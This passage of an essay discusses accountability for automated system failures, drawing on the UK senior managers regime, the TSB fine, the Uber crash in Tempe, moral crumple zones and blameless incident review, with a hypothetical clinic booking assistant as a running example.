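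In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behavior. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct, had found in 2019 that senior managers were taking accountability more seriously. But many banks couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

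The evaluations measured opinions more than conduct, and the firms knew their own regulators were asking the questions. The regime covered UK banks at the same time, so there was no obvious group of similar UK banks to compare them with. The reported improvement may be real, but scandals, large corporate fines and other new rules could also have contributed to it.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, measures how laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's creditors affected banks in nineteenth-century New England. Bankers who married after such a law took effect had less family wealth at stake if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and suffered larger losses in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability therefore seems to have restrained risky conduct. But those bankers stood to lose money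 whenever their bank failed badly enough, whereas UK regulators have fined very few senior managers under the modern regime.

One of the few fines involved a technology supply chain. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform run by SABIS, another company in the same group, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on SABIS's assurances that the platform was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023 after finding that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly, including by getting enough evidence that SABIS was ready. TSB had been fined a total of £48.65 million in 2022.

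The TSB decision shows that taking "reasonable steps" can require a senior manager to do more than rely on a supplier's word. A hospital group executive with a similar duty would have reason to ask a model provider for test results before accepting an update. But the fine came five years after the failure, and a single case can't show whether other managers now question suppliers more closely or just collect more letters of assurance.

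### The moral crumple zone

Regulators penalized Abarca for decisions within his own area of responsibility. In other cases, blame falls on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers by absorbing blame, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

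Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The plane's autopilot disconnected after ice blocked its speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they didn't understand. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish accepts that they made mistakes but argues that automation had left them with less practice and little time to recover.

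The clinic's software team could become a moral crumple zone. Suppose the provider gives no notice of updates, and the clinic's director refuses the team time for testing and then dismisses the team's head over the wrong bookings. The head takes most of the blame despite having the least control over the failure. Blaming the head would be much more reasonable if the team had received notice and ignored it.

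### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 43 miles per hour, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software first classified her as a vehicle, then kept changing the classification. Each time, it discarded her earlier path, so it failed to predict that she was moving into the car's lane. Uber's developers had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

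The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited a second before responding. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake unnecessarily. By the time the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gently in that situation instead of braking as hard as possible. Immediate braking at 7 meters per second squared would have slowed the car from 43 to about 15 miles per hour by the point of impact, assuming no delay in the brakes. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

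The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber turned off during automated driving to stop it and Uber's driving system from interfering with each other. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

Vasquez had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that she was watching her phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching a video and said she had been looking at work messages on another device.

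| Who | Relevant decisions or failures | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, as developer | Didn't prepare the software for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and delayed emergency braking | Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company |
| Uber, as test operator | Turned off Volvo's braking, removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings | The same decision covered the company |
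| Arizona's officials | Allowed tests on public roads with little oversight | No charges |
| Vasquez | Failed to watch the road | Charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation |

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

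According to The Information, an Uber manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that the company's test cars were having too many accidents. Miller recommended putting two people in each car, but didn't have the authority to change the tests.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a real chance to prevent the death, and watching the road was her main task, so it is reasonable to assign her some blame. But she had no control over the software, the disabled emergency braking system or the decision to make her work alone. Psychologists had known for decades that people struggle to stay alert while monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Uber could have planned for lapses of attention much more easily than an operator could have avoided them on every trip.

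Uber made its safety improvements years before Vasquez was convicted in 2023. By the time the NTSB finished its report in 2019, Uber had restored the second operator, allowed Volvo's emergency braking to work during automated driving and removed the one-second delay. Those changes followed the death, Arizona's suspension of Uber's tests and the federal investigation. Punishing Vasquez might make other operators more attentive, but it couldn't have caused those engineering changes.

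### One accountable person for each system

The Uber case also supports deciding in advance who is accountable. If one senior person were accountable for each AI system, others would know whom to warn, and that person would have a reason to look for gaps between teams. Investigators would also have someone to question other than the operator. In the booking example, the clinic's director could name an executive who must approve the assistant's use and answer for wrong bookings. Miller's warning might have had more effect at Uber if one executive had known they would have to answer for ignoring it.

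This argument depends on the person knowing enough to judge the risk. Nobody can understand every part of a large composite AI system, but an executive can ask for an explanation of how the parts interact and refuse to approve the system without one. But the clinic's executive has no right to see the provider's tests unless a contract grants that right. Without that information, the executive's signature would show only that the clinic had accepted a risk it didn't understand.

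Like the owner of the trial bookings, the person must also be able to stop the system and change the conditions that make it dangerous. Vasquez could brake, but only Uber's managers could put a second operator in the car. Formal authority may not be enough either, if the person would lose a promotion for stopping the system for a day.

The consequences must be credible as well. A manager who sees a one in 200 chance of a fine the size of Abarca's faces an expected loss of about £408, which is small compared with a large bonus for launching on time. Losing a job or a reputation would matter more. A company could also hold back part of the bonus until the system had run for some time, although that would give the manager a financial reason to hide failures.

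The fourth requirement is that the accountable person still reports mistakes and lets others report them. In 2018, Jes Staley of Barclays became the first chief executive fined under the UK regime, for trying to identify the writer of an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a senior hire. Personal accountability didn't prevent this. The person in charge of a system may have the most to lose when someone exposes its faults, so engineers also need a way to raise concerns without going through that person.

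Naming one person is therefore most useful where a senior manager controls most of the system, as at Uber. It is less useful at a small clinic that depends on two outside suppliers, unless each supplier also names someone with authority over its own part. Even then, everyone else should remain responsible for their own work, because engineers who expect one executive to answer for everything may feel less need to check what they build. None of the studies of banking or software tested for that effect.

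### Blameless incident review

Many software companies try to encourage engineers to report failures by keeping reviews separate from punishment. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers give a detailed account of what they did, saw and expected, without fear of punishment. Reviewers assume that the actions made sense to the engineers at the time, and ask why. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends much the same approach.

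Blameless reviews keep one part of accountability, since engineers still have to explain their conduct to colleagues. They remove formal penalties, but an engineer who repeatedly makes careless mistakes will still lose colleagues' respect. The interviews by Alami and Ernst suggest that engineers care about this respect.

#### Whether punishment reduces reporting

A simple calculation shows why punishment could discourage reporting. Suppose an engineer has made a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it brings a penalty r. Hiding it brings a larger penalty c, but only if someone discovers it, which happens with probability d. An engineer who considers only the penalties will report the mistake if

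r < d × c.

If a hidden mistake has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty for reporting it must be less than a fifth of the penalty for hiding it to give engineers an incentive to report. If better logs raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the penalty for reporting could be up to four-fifths of the penalty for hiding. An employer that punishes both equally gives engineers a reason to hide any mistake that might go unnoticed. Some engineers will report out of conscience anyway, but an employer shouldn't rely on that.

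Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and publicity. A new law then promised confidentiality and protection from penalties for most reported mistakes, and made it an offense not to report. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which are a fairer comparison, roughly tripled. The law changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from removing punishment and how much from requiring reports. Controllers had probably been leaving many incidents unreported before the law, so the increase doesn't mean that flying became more dangerous.

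Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight units and expected better teams to make fewer medication errors. Instead, units whose nurses described a more open and supportive manager had higher rates of detected errors. A researcher who didn't know these results interviewed the staff and found that people in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes. The sample was small, and Edmondson couldn't measure undetected errors, but her explanation fits the Danish experience. It also implies that a director who punishes teams for the number of errors they report may be punishing the most honest teams.

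#### Critics of blameless review

In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the medical researchers Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost accept that blame is the wrong response to most honest mistakes, but argue that hospitals had taken the idea too far. Many doctors and nurses still failed to clean their hands as required, years after hospitals had made it easy. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for people who kept breaking a clear rule, backed by strong evidence, after training and warnings. At the clinic, this would mean treating an engineer who misunderstood a date format differently from one who repeatedly skipped the trial booking despite having time to make it.

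J. Paul Reed, a consultant on software operations, doubts that people can avoid blaming others. Reed argues that teams should acknowledge their tendency to blame and watch for its effects, because calling a meeting blameless doesn't stop people from judging one another. A manager may ask sympathetic questions in the review but still consider the mistake when deciding on promotions. Engineers who notice this will become less candid, even if the company's policy never changes.

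Blameless review can also let managers avoid difficult questions about their own conduct. If reviewers of the Tempe crash had concluded only that "the process failed," nobody would have had to explain why Uber removed the second operator. Reviewers can ask the person who made that decision to explain it, without threatening to dismiss them. The company can reserve penalties for recklessness, deliberate violations and concealment, and have someone outside the review decide when to impose them.

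Evidence that blameless reviews make software safer comes mostly from companies' own experience. More reports help only if someone acts on them. A company could test whether its reviews improve safety by counting how many led to a completed repair and checking whether the same kind of fault came back. Counting reports alone would not show this, because the number will rise if people become more willing to file them.

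Legal liability also makes reviews across company boundaries harder. If the provider admits to the clinic that it changed the date format without notice, the clinic could use the admission in a claim for damages, so the provider's lawyers may tell its engineers to stay silent even if they want to explain what happened. The Danish law dealt with a similar problem by keeping controllers' reports confidential. The clinic and its suppliers could agree in their contracts to share incident reports and not use them as evidence against one another, while leaving the clinic free to prove a claim from its own logs. The agreement couldn't bind the patients, who would keep their right to sue.
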